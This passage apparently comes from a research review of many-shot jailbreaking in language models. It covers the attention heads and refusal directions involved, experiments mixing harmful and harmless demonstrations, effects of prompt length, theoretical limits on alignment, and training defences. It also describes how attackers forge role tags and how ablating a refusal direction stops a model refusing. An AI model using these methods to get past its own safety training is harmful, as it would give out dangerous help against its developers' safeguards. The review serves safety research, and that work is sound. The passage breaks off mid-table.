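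To find the parts responsible, they used path patching on Google's Gemma 2 9B. They ran the model on two prompts, one with ordinary sums and one with off-by-one sums. Then they took the output of one head from the ordinary run, put it into the off-by-one run, and let the change affect only a chosen later part of the network. If the answer moved from 7 back towards 6, that connection had helped to add the one. They started from the model's output and worked backwards, and this led them to three groups of heads:

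- Previous-token heads act on the demonstrations. By the equals sign in "1+1=", the model has already prepared the answer 2. At the next token it meets a 3, and these heads appear to record the discrepancy.
- Function-induction heads act at the final equals sign. They attend to the answers in the demonstrations, pick up the recorded discrepancies and write out "add one".
- Consolidation heads, in the last two layers, seem to combine this with the model's own sum.

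The arrangement works like an ordinary induction head, except that it copies a function instead of a token. Ye, Jia and Ren then replaced the outputs of six function-induction heads with those from the ordinary run. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to zero, and the model went back to ordinary addition with 100% accuracy. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference.

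Each head carries only part of the rule. When the input was $x$, one head promoted $x+1$, another suppressed $x$, and another promoted every digit greater than $x$. The researchers added the outputs of nine such heads to a prompt that only asked the model to repeat a number, and together they pushed its answer up by one.

The same groups of heads appeared in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, although the consolidation heads were less clear in Mistral. In Gemma, the six heads also helped with other tasks, including a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet and multiple-choice questions whose answers were all one letter off. The heads don't fully explain Gemma's performance on these tasks, since it still got some answers right without them.

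The heads handled conditional rules poorly. In base-8 addition, a model that starts from the ordinary sum has to correct it only when a digit carries over. Gemma failed to make the correction, or made only part of it, in more than 80% of the cases that needed one. If safety-related rules work in a similar way, models should learn "answer whatever the user asks" more easily than a rule that applies only to some requests. Nobody has shown that safety-related rules work this way, but the guess would fit how readily models learn general compliance.

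Ye, Jia and Ren point out that their results have the same form as those of Halawi and colleagues. The model first computes its usual answer, $y = g(x)$, and then applies a change learned from the prompt, $z = f(y)$. For swapped labels, $g$ classifies the review and $f$ swaps the label. In a many-shot jailbreak, $y$ could perhaps be a refusal, which $f$ replaces with compliance. However, Ye, Jia and Ren tested only rules that shift a number or a letter, and they say they are not claiming a universal mechanism.

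### What the pattern competes with

The rule taught in a jailbreak has to override a refusal, just as the rule taught in off-by-one addition has to override the ordinary sum, so researchers also need to know how a model refuses. In the most influential work on this question, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in the activations largely controls whether a model refuses.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, explain how to compute the refusal direction. Like Bigelow and colleagues' steering directions, it is the difference between two averages. The researchers subtract the average activations at the end of harmless instructions from those at the end of harmful ones, which gives a candidate direction for every layer. They keep the candidate that works best on further examples, usually one from a middle layer, and scale it to a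 length of 1. Removing the component along this direction from a model's activations stops the model from refusing, and adding the direction makes it refuse more.

Two papers suggest that a single direction does not always account for refusal. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026), removing a single direction cut the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 95% to 13% in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, but only from 95% to 89% in a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained to reason before answering. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), one direction accounted for refusal in Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more, where refusal seems to occupy several directions at once.

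A model's internal signals for recognising harm and for refusing are also separate, at least in some layers. According to *HARC* (2026), successful jailbreaks suppress both signals while the model reads the prompt. The signals can return strongly while the model writes its answer, but by then it is already complying. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise found that internal features linked to refusal are much weaker when a jailbreak succeeds than when the model reads the plain harmful request.

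### Continuation heads and safety heads

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads on each side of this competition. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue text. They used path patching to find a small set of influential heads in the middle and late layers, then switched these off one at a time. They called a head a safety head if switching it off made the jailbreak succeed more often, and a continuation head if switching it off made the jailbreak succeed less often.

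As a further test, they multiplied the output of selected heads by five. These are the jailbreak's success rates on Llama 2 for three sets of harmful requests:

| Heads strengthened | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 26% | 58% |
| One safety head | 12% | 21% | 41% |
| Three safety heads | 4% | 16% | 16% |
| One continuation head | 54% | 53% | 88% |
| Three continuation heads | 64% | 63% | 92% |

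The two kinds of head have opposite effects, and a single continuation head has a surprisingly large effect. The safety heads functioned differently in the two models. Deng and colleagues asked the models to judge whether requests were harmful, in a format that separated this judgement from the decision to refuse. With its safety heads turned off, Llama 2 recognised 52% of the harmful requests instead of 89%. Qwen's recognition did not change, which suggests that its safety heads mostly carry out the refusal. A finding about safety heads in one model may therefore not apply to another.

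Deng and colleagues did not test many-shot prompts, but Yin, Han and Li tested them, along with several other attacks, on Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. They compared harmful requests that the models refused with versions of the same requests that got through. In each model, about 20 heads, mostly in the earliest layers, contributed to the refusal signal for the plain request but contributed much less under attack. A similar number, mainly in the middle layers, responded even more strongly under attack.

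Suppressing the early heads directly made the models answer most requests they would otherwise have refused, but suppressing random heads did not. The words of the attack caused the loss, while the words of the harmful request affected both groups of heads about equally. So a model can still detect that a request is harmful while answering it.

These results suggest that demonstrations might overcome refusal by strengthening the heads that continue the pattern or by weakening the heads that contribute to the refusal. Chen and colleagues' finding that a harmful request drifts towards the harmless ones as demonstrations accumulate fits weakening slightly better, but strengthening could be happening at the same time. Yin, Han and Li pooled all their attacks, and only a few hundred of about 10,000 attempts met their criteria, so their averages are weak evidence about many-shot prompts in particular.

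### How much the head experiments can show

The evidence for the circuit view comes from two sets of studies that nobody has yet connected. The studies of swapped labels and off-by-one sums trace how demonstrations change an answer, but the answer is only a word or a number that safety training isn't meant to change. The studies of refusal deal with harmful requests, but mostly without demonstrations. A direct test would compare two long prompts that differ only in whether the assistant in the demonstrations complies or refuses, and use path patching to find the heads that carry the difference to the final reply.

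Another weakness is that the models studied are small. Nearly all have fewer than 10 billion parameters, although Halawi and colleagues included one with 20 billion. The results have already changed with size. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, induction heads and function-vector heads were about equally important, and in the Qwen3 family the refusal direction stopped being sufficient somewhere below 8 billion parameters. It would be rash to assume that the findings hold in models hundreds of times larger.

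Removing a head also gives only limited evidence of what it does. If accuracy changes, the head contributed to the behaviour, but it may only have passed on information computed elsewhere in the model. If accuracy stays the same, another head may have taken over. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes earlier experiments by Bansal and colleagues, who removed heads one after another, starting with those that copied least well. Copying ability fell almost steadily from the first removals, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute to it. A list of five or six heads therefore probably includes only the most visible parts of a larger system.

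A model can learn a swapped rule without attention heads. Mamba2 was one of the models that learned flipped labels in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*. It is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running summary and has no attention heads. Its learning curve had qualitatively the same shape as those of models with attention. An explanation of the curve that depends on the details of attention must therefore be too narrow, even if attention heads are responsible for the learning in transformers.

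### Heads as the machinery of the evidence view

Several designs may give similar curves because they all approximate the same calculation. The evidence view describes such a calculation, and a transformer could use attention heads to carry it out. Some heads would record which behaviour each demonstration supports, as the previous-token heads do in off-by-one addition. Later heads would combine these records and write the result into the residual stream. Yan and colleagues' small transformers roughly fit this account, since their activations held a weighted average of directions for different tasks.

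Attention heads don't match Bayes' rule exactly, because Bayes' rule adds up evidence and an attention head averages it. A hundred demonstrations that all agree are much stronger evidence than ten, but their average is the same. To treat the two cases differently, the model needs information about the number of demonstrations. The start token's share of attention could provide it, because that share falls as demonstrations are added, and $n$ demonstrations together receive a share of $n/(n+c)$ for some constant $c$. Their combined share rises quickly at first and then levels off, which might be why later examples have less effect in real models than Bayes' rule implies.

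If nothing in the later layers made up for the levelling off, the two accounts would differ on very long prompts. Suppose that a model's log-odds of complying start at −4, that the demonstrations can add at most 6, and that $c$ is 16. The demonstrations add 3 after 16 examples and 4 after 32, so compliance becomes more likely than refusal beyond that point. If safety training lowers the starting point to −8, the demonstrations can never raise the log-odds above −2, and refusal stays more likely. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, a lower starting point only means that the attacker needs a longer prompt.

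Claude 2.0's rate of harmful answers was still rising at 205 demonstrations, but it could still level off with more. A million-token context window holds thousands of demonstrations, which may be enough to show whether the rate levels off or keeps rising slowly.

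## What the model picks up from the examples: compliance, content, format or length

The evidence view and the circuit view both assume that a many-shot prompt teaches the model a mapping, but something cruder may be going on. The model might pick up a general habit of complying and answer whatever comes next. It might learn a narrower rule, that this assistant answers harmful requests. It might copy only the format of the replies, since a reply that opens like a helpful answer tends to continue as one. Or it might learn nothing from the examples and refuse less often just because the prompt is long. In their simplest forms, these explanations predict different results when a researcher changes the prompt:

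| Explanation | Swap harmful examples for harmless ones | Add harmless examples | Add meaningless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of complying | No change | More compliance | No change |
| Rule about harmful requests | Less compliance | No change | No change |
| Copied format | No change | More compliance until the model has learned the format | No change |
| Length | No change | More compliance | More compliance |

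None of them predicts that adding harmless examples will make a model refuse more often, but in some models it does.

### Labels or format

Researchers had already argued about a similar question for ordinary tasks. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave each example in a prompt a random label, so a film review might be marked POS or NEG regardless of what it said. They tested six language models, each used in two ways, on 26 sets of questions, normally with 16 examples. Random labels usually lowered the models' scores by no more than 5 percentage points, and the models still did better with the examples than without them.

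Other changes lowered scores more. In most set-ups, replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model which labels are possible, what kind of text to expect and how to lay out the answer.

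Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at these experiments in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* and found that the labels did affect models in some settings. In the original results, for example, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification tasks when every label was wrong.

Random labels are also a poor test of whether a model can learn a new rule, because they don't contain one. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* points out that such a test only checks whether the model still gives the correct answer. A model could ignore random labels as noise and still follow labels that are consistently swapped.

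Some models seem to learn little more than the format. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) reports that two audio-processing models followed the demonstrated format equally well when the researchers shuffled the labels. It concludes that such models mostly do not learn which label goes with which sound.

Models probably learn format quickly. In Min and colleagues' tests, accuracy hardly improved after eight examples, and they suggest that a few examples are enough to convey the layout and the set of labels. But Claude 2.0's rate of harmful answers was still rising between 128 and 205 demonstrations, which is hard to explain if the model was only learning format.

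### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated compliance from content by mixing demonstrations in which the assistant helpfully answered harmful requests with ones in which it helpfully answered harmless requests. They presented the demonstrations as earlier turns of the conversation, with the harmless ones first, and cut each to 2,000 characters to keep the lengths similar.

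Each conversation ended with one of 1,404 harmful requests from three public test sets. Dai and Patel tried each request with two different samples of demonstrations and used a classifier to identify refusals. They counted all other replies as compliance, which would include answers too vague to be useful.

They tested three hypotheses:

- **Total count:** only the total number of demonstrations matters, so 64 harmless examples should work as well as 64 harmful ones.
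- **Harmful count:** only the harmful examples matter, so adding harmless ones should change nothing.
- **Joint count:** both numbers matter, and harmless examples could raise or lower compliance.

To test the first hypothesis, they varied the share of harmful examples from none to all while holding the total number of examples fixed, at totals between 4 and 128. In Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3.1 32B, compliance generally rose with the harmful share, and the differences were statistically significant at every total. These models had therefore learned more than a general habit of complying.

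The harmless examples came from ordinary chat requests, innocent questions that sound risky, and rewritten versions of the harmful requests. One rewrite changed a request for instructions on building a bomb to one for building a PC. The three models showed the same trend with all three sources, so differences in topic or wording are unlikely to explain it.

None of the mixtures had much effect on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Dai and Patel reject the total-count hypothesis for this model too, but the evidence is weak. When they used the rewritten requests, the harmful share made no significant difference at any total.

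For the other two hypotheses, they fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32, added harmless ones, and fitted a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1)$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model complies, $N_h$ is the number of harmful examples and $N_b$ the number of harmless ones. If $\beta_2$ is zero, harmless examples have no effect. If it is negative, they lower compliance. Going from no harmless examples to 31 multiplies the odds of compliance by $32^{\beta_2}$, which gives the last column of this table:

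| Model | Compliance with no examples | $\beta_2$ | Effect of 31 harmless examples on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | × 1.12 |

If Gemma would otherwise comply half the time, 31 harmless examples would reduce that to about a third. The increase for GPT-OSS is tiny and may be due to chance. Its p-value is 0.011, but the test treats about 42,000 replies as independent even though the same requests recur.

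Llama complied 10.5 points less often with 64 examples than with none, even though 16 of the examples showed an assistant answering harmful requests.

Dai and Patel suggest that harmless exchanges cue Llama and Gemma to act in their usual role as a helpful and harmless assistant. But an assistant would answer a harmless question whether or not it refuses harmful ones, so on the simplest Bayesian reading such an exchange is no evidence either way. That reading fits OLMo better than Llama or Gemma. An attention head that averages over the demonstrations could also explain the drop, because each harmless example reduces the harmful share of the average.

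### The order of the examples

In those tests, the harmful examples came immediately before the final request. To find out whether this mattered, Dai and Patel arranged 32 harmless and 32 harmful examples in five different orders. Compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last and lowest when they came first or in the middle, with alternating and random orders falling in between. Putting the harmful examples last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. For GPT-OSS, compliance differed by no more than a point or two between any of the orders.

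Putting the harmful examples first or in the middle gave nearly the same result, so the effect seems to depend on whether any are near the end. The position of examples also matters in ordinary in-context learning. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) credits Zhao and colleagues (2021) with identifying a recency bias, a tendency to favour the answers in the last examples. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, found that moving the examples to a different part of the prompt changed the accuracy of ten open models and affected small ones most.

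The order experiment is good evidence against an explanation based only on length. The prompts had the same mix of examples and about the same number of words, yet Gemma's compliance varied by 35 points depending on the order of the examples. This is also evidence against an explanation based only on a general habit of complying, because the assistant complied in every example in every prompt.

### Copying the format while refusing

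Dai and Patel also tested whether models learn format and compliance together. They began every demonstrated answer with the same words, either a neutral "Answer:" or a cheerful promise to help, and checked whether the models began their own answers the same way.

Llama clearly learned the format, but that didn't determine whether it complied. It kept the neutral opening in 86.9% of its refusals, so it typically wrote "Answer:" before refusing. In the other condition, it promised to help before refusing in 51.5% of its refusals. It copied the neutral opening in 86% to 92% of all replies regardless of the harmful share, while its compliance ranged from 10.5 points below to 17 points above the level with no examples.

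Gemma used the promise to help in 52.1% of its compliant answers and in only 0.1% of its refusals. Dai and Patel infer that refusing overrides any format Gemma has learned. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma apparently left out the neutral opening even when it complied. It copied that opening in less than 3% of all replies, although it complied with more than half of the requests in comparable prompts. GPT-OSS generally gave a standard refusal message and copied neither opening.

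Format can still affect compliance. The promise to help raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo but lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase may have made Gemma more cautious or disrupted how it normally begins a helpful answer.

### A habit that disappeared during training

OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from successive stages of training, so Dai and Patel could check when harmless examples stopped affecting harmful compliance. After supervised fine-tuning, $\beta_2$ was +0.092, meaning that 31 harmless examples raised the odds of harmful compliance by about 38%. It was −0.011 after preference optimisation and −0.012 after a final stage of reinforcement learning, neither significantly different from zero.

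The early version therefore had something of a general habit of complying, which the finished model lacked. Dai and Patel call preference optimisation the critical stage in their abstract, but in their results section they say more cautiously that it coincides with the change. The comparison covers only one family of models and cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of the data used with it.

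Harmless examples can also weaken refusal when developers use them to update a model's weights. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 versions of eight chat models, fine-tuned on harmless data. Some versions complied with most harmful requests, but their activations at the end of a request still distinguished harmful from harmless ones as well as before. Just before the answer began, however, the activations for harmful requests had shifted towards those for harmless ones. These models used the distinction less, much as one would expect if they had learned a general habit of complying.

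### Examples to continue and examples to read

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmful content alone can change a model's behaviour, regardless of how the prompt presents it. They gave models eight pieces of reckless advice on finance and extreme sports, then asked about other things, such as loneliness after moving abroad. The outcome was emergent misalignment, in which narrow examples of bad behaviour lead to bad answers on unrelated questions. This differs from compliance with harmful requests, so the results bear only indirectly on many-shot jailbreaking.

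Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time when the bad advice appeared as documents to consult, and about 30 percentage points more often when the same advice appeared as demonstrations.

The question-and-answer layout had no effect when the researchers labelled the exchanges as bad examples or as other people's cases, so the layout was not responsible. An explicit request to continue in the same style raised the rate from zero to 54% on one set of finance questions, while the same request with safe advice of matching length left it at zero. The prompt had to contain both harmful content and a reason to treat it as a pattern to follow.

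Ye and colleagues suggest that forged assistant turns work because the model takes them for its own. In Liu and colleagues' tests, perceived authorship seemed to matter in some models but was not enough by itself. When they placed the bad advice in genuine assistant turns without asking the model to continue the pattern, the rate never exceeded 5%. When they did ask, Gemini followed advice from assistant turns and from tool output about equally, while Grok 4.1 mostly followed advice from assistant turns.

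Liu and colleagues found no such effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. In Gemini, the finance examples had the strongest effect when there were two to eight of them. The effect weakened in longer prompts as refusals increased, which is the opposite of what the length explanation predicts.

### Long text without harmful examples

The main evidence that prompt length matters comes from *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges, ordinary prose or meaningless text, then made a harmful request. In several models, the harmless and meaningless material worked about as well as the harmful examples, or better. When they varied the number of examples within a given length, the attacks' success rate tracked prompt length more closely than the number of examples.

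But the prompts in these comparisons also opened with a malicious instruction that gave the model a role to play, and the models largely resisted when the instruction was safe. As prompts got longer, attack success typically rose, fell and then rose again near the longest lengths. If length simply weakened the models' resistance, success would have risen steadily. The experiments also used only 50 harmful requests, too few to measure small differences well.

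In Kim and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, harmless exchanges worked better than harmful ones, but in Dai and Patel's later study, harmless exchanges lowered compliance. The malicious instruction could explain this conflict if harmful examples made the model more likely to reject it and harmless ones did not. Kim and colleagues also tested the base version of the model, where harmful examples worked better, as one would expect from in-context learning. Instruction tuning made the model more resistant to harmful examples and less resistant to harmless ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, and that training may have covered only attacks that use harmful examples.

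Other studies filled the prompt with text that did not imitate a many-shot attack. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) paired unsafe instructions with random words, an unrelated document or a related document, all of the same length. The four models in this test were least safe with the related document. In a second test, the Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the documents got longer. GPT-4o became less safe with the first 500 words and then changed little, so the content probably mattered more than the length.

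The paper's headline comparison exaggerates the effect of adding a document. Llama 3.1 8B responded safely to 74% of the instructions when they were given alone and to 13% when a document was added. With a document, a case counts as safe only if the model passes twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after. A model with an independent 74% chance of passing each time would score 55%, so the stricter scoring explains some of the drop, but not most of it.

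Padding can make agents refuse harmful tasks more often or less often. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of random text to harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, and GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, or to half its starting level according to the main text. By then Grok could no longer complete harmless tasks either, so it may have refused less because it had lost track of the task.

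Long text could also weaken a safety check by diluting the harmful part, so that it makes up less of the input. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, separated the effect of dilution from that of length in guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. They either surrounded a piece of unsafe text with harmless encyclopedia articles or repeated it to fill the same space. As the input grew from about 250 words to 32,000, detection fell from 76% to 25% with the harmless filler, but only from 85% to 68% with repetition.

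Crowding out therefore explained most of the loss, although a chat model deciding whether to refuse may behave differently from a guard model. The final request in a many-shot prompt is also a tiny fraction of the text, but most of the other text is harmful too. Crowding out might also explain why harmless examples help Llama and Gemma refuse, if those examples draw attention away from the harmful ones.

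Long conversations with a persistent attacker are harder to interpret because the attacker keeps pressing for harmful answers as the context grows. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that safety fell from nearly complete to about 45% within 11 steps, but it does not claim that accumulated context was the only cause. Length alone doesn't disable refusal in every model. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that 15 frontier models generally refused plainly stated harmful requests in its long-context tests.

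### Which explanations survive

The rule about harmful requests best fits the finished OLMo model's behaviour, because harmful examples raised its compliance and harmless ones had no clear effect. The order of the examples also mattered, so compliance did not depend only on their number. A general habit of complying is plausible for the version of OLMo that had received only supervised fine-tuning, though harmful examples may have had a stronger effect than harmless ones there too.

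In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4, harmful content matters, but the rule alone does not explain why harmless examples restore refusal. Copied format is not the main cause in either model. Length may contribute in Llama, especially when the prompt also contains a malicious instruction. GPT-OSS was so resistant that the mixed examples showed little about what it learns. Nobody appears to have run the mixed-example test on the largest current models. Claude 2.0's results do not settle the question because its prompts contained no harmless examples for comparison.

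One experiment could distinguish between the remaining explanations for Llama and Gemma. Researchers would place 16 harmful examples directly before the final request, and put harmless exchanges, ordinary prose or meaningless text of equal length before those examples. They would run each version with and without a malicious instruction, and judge both whether the model refused and whether its answers were harmful.

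If harmless exchanges lower compliance by reinforcing the model's usual role, prose and meaningless text should not lower it. If they lower it by crowding out the harmful examples, all three fillers should do so. If length weakens refusal, all three should raise compliance. If they raise compliance only when the prompt also contains the malicious instruction, this would explain why the two studies of Llama disagree.

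## Whether training can remove the weakness

Developers might try to train a model not to pick up bad behaviour from examples. Whether this can work depends on how closely the weakness is tied to in-context learning. If both use the same process, the training could damage a useful ability. But a shared process can still treat different examples differently. The dispute is about whether training can make a model selective in this way, and whether it would stay selective in very long prompts.

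### Millière's argument

The philosopher Raphaël Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, argues that the weakness comes from the same ability that makes language models useful. It should therefore be intrinsically difficult to remove without severely reducing what they can do. The argument has roughly six steps:

1. In-context learning works like temporary fine-tuning. Some research suggests that a transformer sorts the text of a prompt into inputs and targets, and that its layers then reduce the error on them, much as training does. Each demonstration acts like a training step, although the weights stay the same.
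2. Real fine-tuning easily undoes safety training. Millière cites an experiment in which 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs were enough to make a model break its rules in over 99% of tests on new questions.
3. Demonstrations should therefore undo it too. Safety training changes which task a model infers from a prompt but does not erase the abilities behind the other tasks, so a prompt can bring them back.
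4. Longer context windows leave room for more demonstrations, and so for more of this temporary training.
5. The goals of safety training conflict. Developers want a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and an attacker can make a refusal look unhelpful or unkind.
6. A useful model has to follow almost any instruction or example. It is hard to restrict this ability on dangerous inputs without also restricting it on others.

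Millière acknowledges that the evidence for the first step comes mostly from small models solving linear problems. Chen and colleagues also treat demonstrations as something like fine-tuning, but they say the consequences for safety are underexplored. The fifth step fits role-play attacks better than many-shot prompts, which don't need to create a conflict between two of the model's goals. Removing this step would not weaken the rest of the argument much.

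The argument depends most on its sixth step, which is also the least certain. A model can need to learn from examples in general without needing to learn from examples of an assistant explaining how to hurt people. Training can change which rules a model takes from its prompt, as instruction tuning did for PaLM on examples with swapped labels, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B hardly responded to harmful demonstrations. Millière was also writing before anyone had published an attempt to train a model against many-shot prompts, so the argument is more useful for explaining why the methods of 2023 failed than for predicting how other methods would perform.

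### A theorem about prompt length

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by proof. They assume that every sentence has a score between −1 (very bad behaviour) and +1 (very good), and that the model's distribution over text is a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

$$P = \alpha\,P_{-} + (1-\alpha)\,P_{+}$$

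Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad part before the model has read a prompt. Safety training makes $\alpha$ small. The proof also needs two conditions:

- The bad part behaves badly after every possible prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number $\gamma$.
- The two parts stay distinguishable. If the bad part writes a text, each new sentence is on average better evidence for $P_{-}$ than for $P_{+}$, by at least $\beta$ in log-odds, however long the text already is.

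Under these conditions, for any small number $\epsilon$, some prompt brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$. The number of sentences this takes is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Suppose that $\beta$ is 5, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\log(1/\alpha)$ is 20, so the bad part starts with a weight of about one in 485 million. Five sentences are then enough for the attack. If further training squared that weight, the attacker would need nine. The required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$ because each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad part by about $e^{\beta}$.

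This is close to the crossover formula in the evidence view, with every example counting equally. Wolf and colleagues also give results for other defences. A system prompt that asks for good behaviour increases the length of the prompt the attacker needs, in proportion to the system prompt's own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved part, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them. Generating $n$ replies and picking the best-behaved one adds $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences to what the attacker must write, which is less than two sentences for a thousand replies in the example above.

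The theorem guarantees only that a successful prompt exists. An extension shows that most sufficiently long prompts sampled from the bad part would work, provided that the evidence doesn't vary too much from sentence to sentence. An attacker can't sample from the bad part directly, but a list of harmful exchanges is plausibly the sort of text that part would produce.

### Whether real models meet the assumptions

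Nobody knows how to extract the two parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to express disagreeable attitudes and treated it as the bad part and the ordinary chat model as the good part. On text written by the disagreeable copy, the gap between the two models' predictions stayed above about 20 per sentence, which would make $\beta$ large.

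They then gave the ordinary chat model longer and longer passages from the disagreeable copy. Its predictions moved towards the copy's, and its behaviour turned bad after roughly three sentences, about as many as they had estimated from the first part of the curve. Adding a standard system prompt with instructions to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

These results have the shape the theory predicts, but they are weak evidence that the mixture exists. The chat model stood in for the good part in one experiment and for the whole mixture in the other. For the bad part, the researchers used a model they had made rather than something they had found inside the chat model. They also tested attitudes (the other was hostility to immigration), and a model might take on an attitude far more easily than it stops refusing dangerous requests.

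The mathematical assumptions are a bigger problem for applying the theorem to all possible training. A language model gives every text some probability above zero, but a small probability of a harmful answer does not show that part of the model behaves badly after every prompt and stays distinguishable for ever, as the theorem assumes. Nonzero probabilities alone therefore do not prove that training can never remove a behaviour completely in the theorem's sense.

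Training could make $\beta$ shrink. If a model had learned to expect long compliant dialogues from attackers, each further exchange would provide little or no evidence against its well-behaved part, much as when $g = 0$ in Bigelow and colleagues' formula. An appendix extends the theory to a $\beta$ that falls as a power law, which changes how the required length depends on $\alpha$. If $\beta$ fell so fast that the total evidence stayed below some limit, the proof would no longer guarantee a successful prompt.

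Safety training might also shorten the prompt needed to produce bad behaviour. With the same stand-ins, Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\beta$ was about five times larger for the chat model than for the pretrained model. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to tell apart from good behaviour. If $\beta$ rose fivefold while $\log(1/\alpha)$ rose only threefold, the safety-trained model would need a shorter prompt than the pretrained one. The theorem doesn't determine how training changes the evidence that each demonstration provides, which is an empirical question.

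### Training that moved only the intercept

In the power law, that evidence shows up in the exponent (how fast the curve falls), not the intercept (where it starts). Anil and colleagues tracked both during the training of Anthropic's models, first at several points in ordinary safety training by supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For insults under both methods, and for deception under reinforcement learning, the intercept rose but the exponent did not fall.

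Reinforcement learning can make a model generally more confident in its most likely answers, which would make any other answer less likely, harmful or not. The researchers ran further experiments to rule this out as the main reason for the higher intercept.

They then trained models on the attack itself. In the supervised version, they wrote harmless replies to many-shot prompts with up to ten demonstrations, fine-tuned a model on them, and tested it on prompts with up to 30. In the reinforcement learning version, they took a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot attacks, again with up to ten demonstrations. A separate preference model penalised harmful answers. Both versions raised the intercept and left the exponent roughly unchanged. Devoting up to half of the training prompts to the attack made no qualitative difference, and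 the floor of the power law did not change noticeably.

The slope did go to zero when the demonstrations showed good behaviour. The fine-tuned model already assigned a high probability to harmless answers, so further examples of them did not make them more likely. Training can therefore flatten a learning curve when the examples match the model's existing behaviour, but this is harder when the examples contradict it.

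A higher intercept may still be enough protection for a model with a small context window. But Anil and colleagues found that combining many-shot prompts with another kind of jailbreak can lower the intercept again, so a developer could not rely on attacks needing a longer prompt.

The finding is consistent with Arora and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1, where the prior was lower but learning was unchanged, and with the theorem's prediction for training that only reduces $\alpha$. It doesn't show that all training must fail. Anil and colleagues leave open that qualitatively different fine-tuning might do better, though they expect it would be hard to do without side effects. The targeted experiments also measured likelihoods, not compliance rates.

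### Training that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their training set had about 4,000 examples and included many-shot attacks with 8 to 65 demonstrations. Each attack ended with a proper reply, which was a refusal if the last request was harmful and a polite answer if the demonstrations contained insults. They trained the model only on this last reply, not on the bad answers before it.

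The researchers also expected attackers to change the tags. A company that hosts a model can strip the real role tags from a user's input, which the researchers call input sanitization. An attacker can respond by forging tags in plain text, such as "(Assistant)" before each invented answer. So in half of the training set's attacks, the researchers put the whole dialogue inside the user's message, with randomly chosen forged tags. The other half used the real tags. The rest of the training set consisted of ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, to preserve the model's ability to converse and learn in context.

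For the test, they put 100 new requests from each of four sets at the end of long many-shot prompts. Most prompts had 48 demonstrations, and those for set C had 28. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each reply was appropriate. Where the two judges disagreed, the table gives both figures as a range:

| Requests | Tags in the attack | Appropriate before training | Appropriate after training |
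|---|---|---|---|
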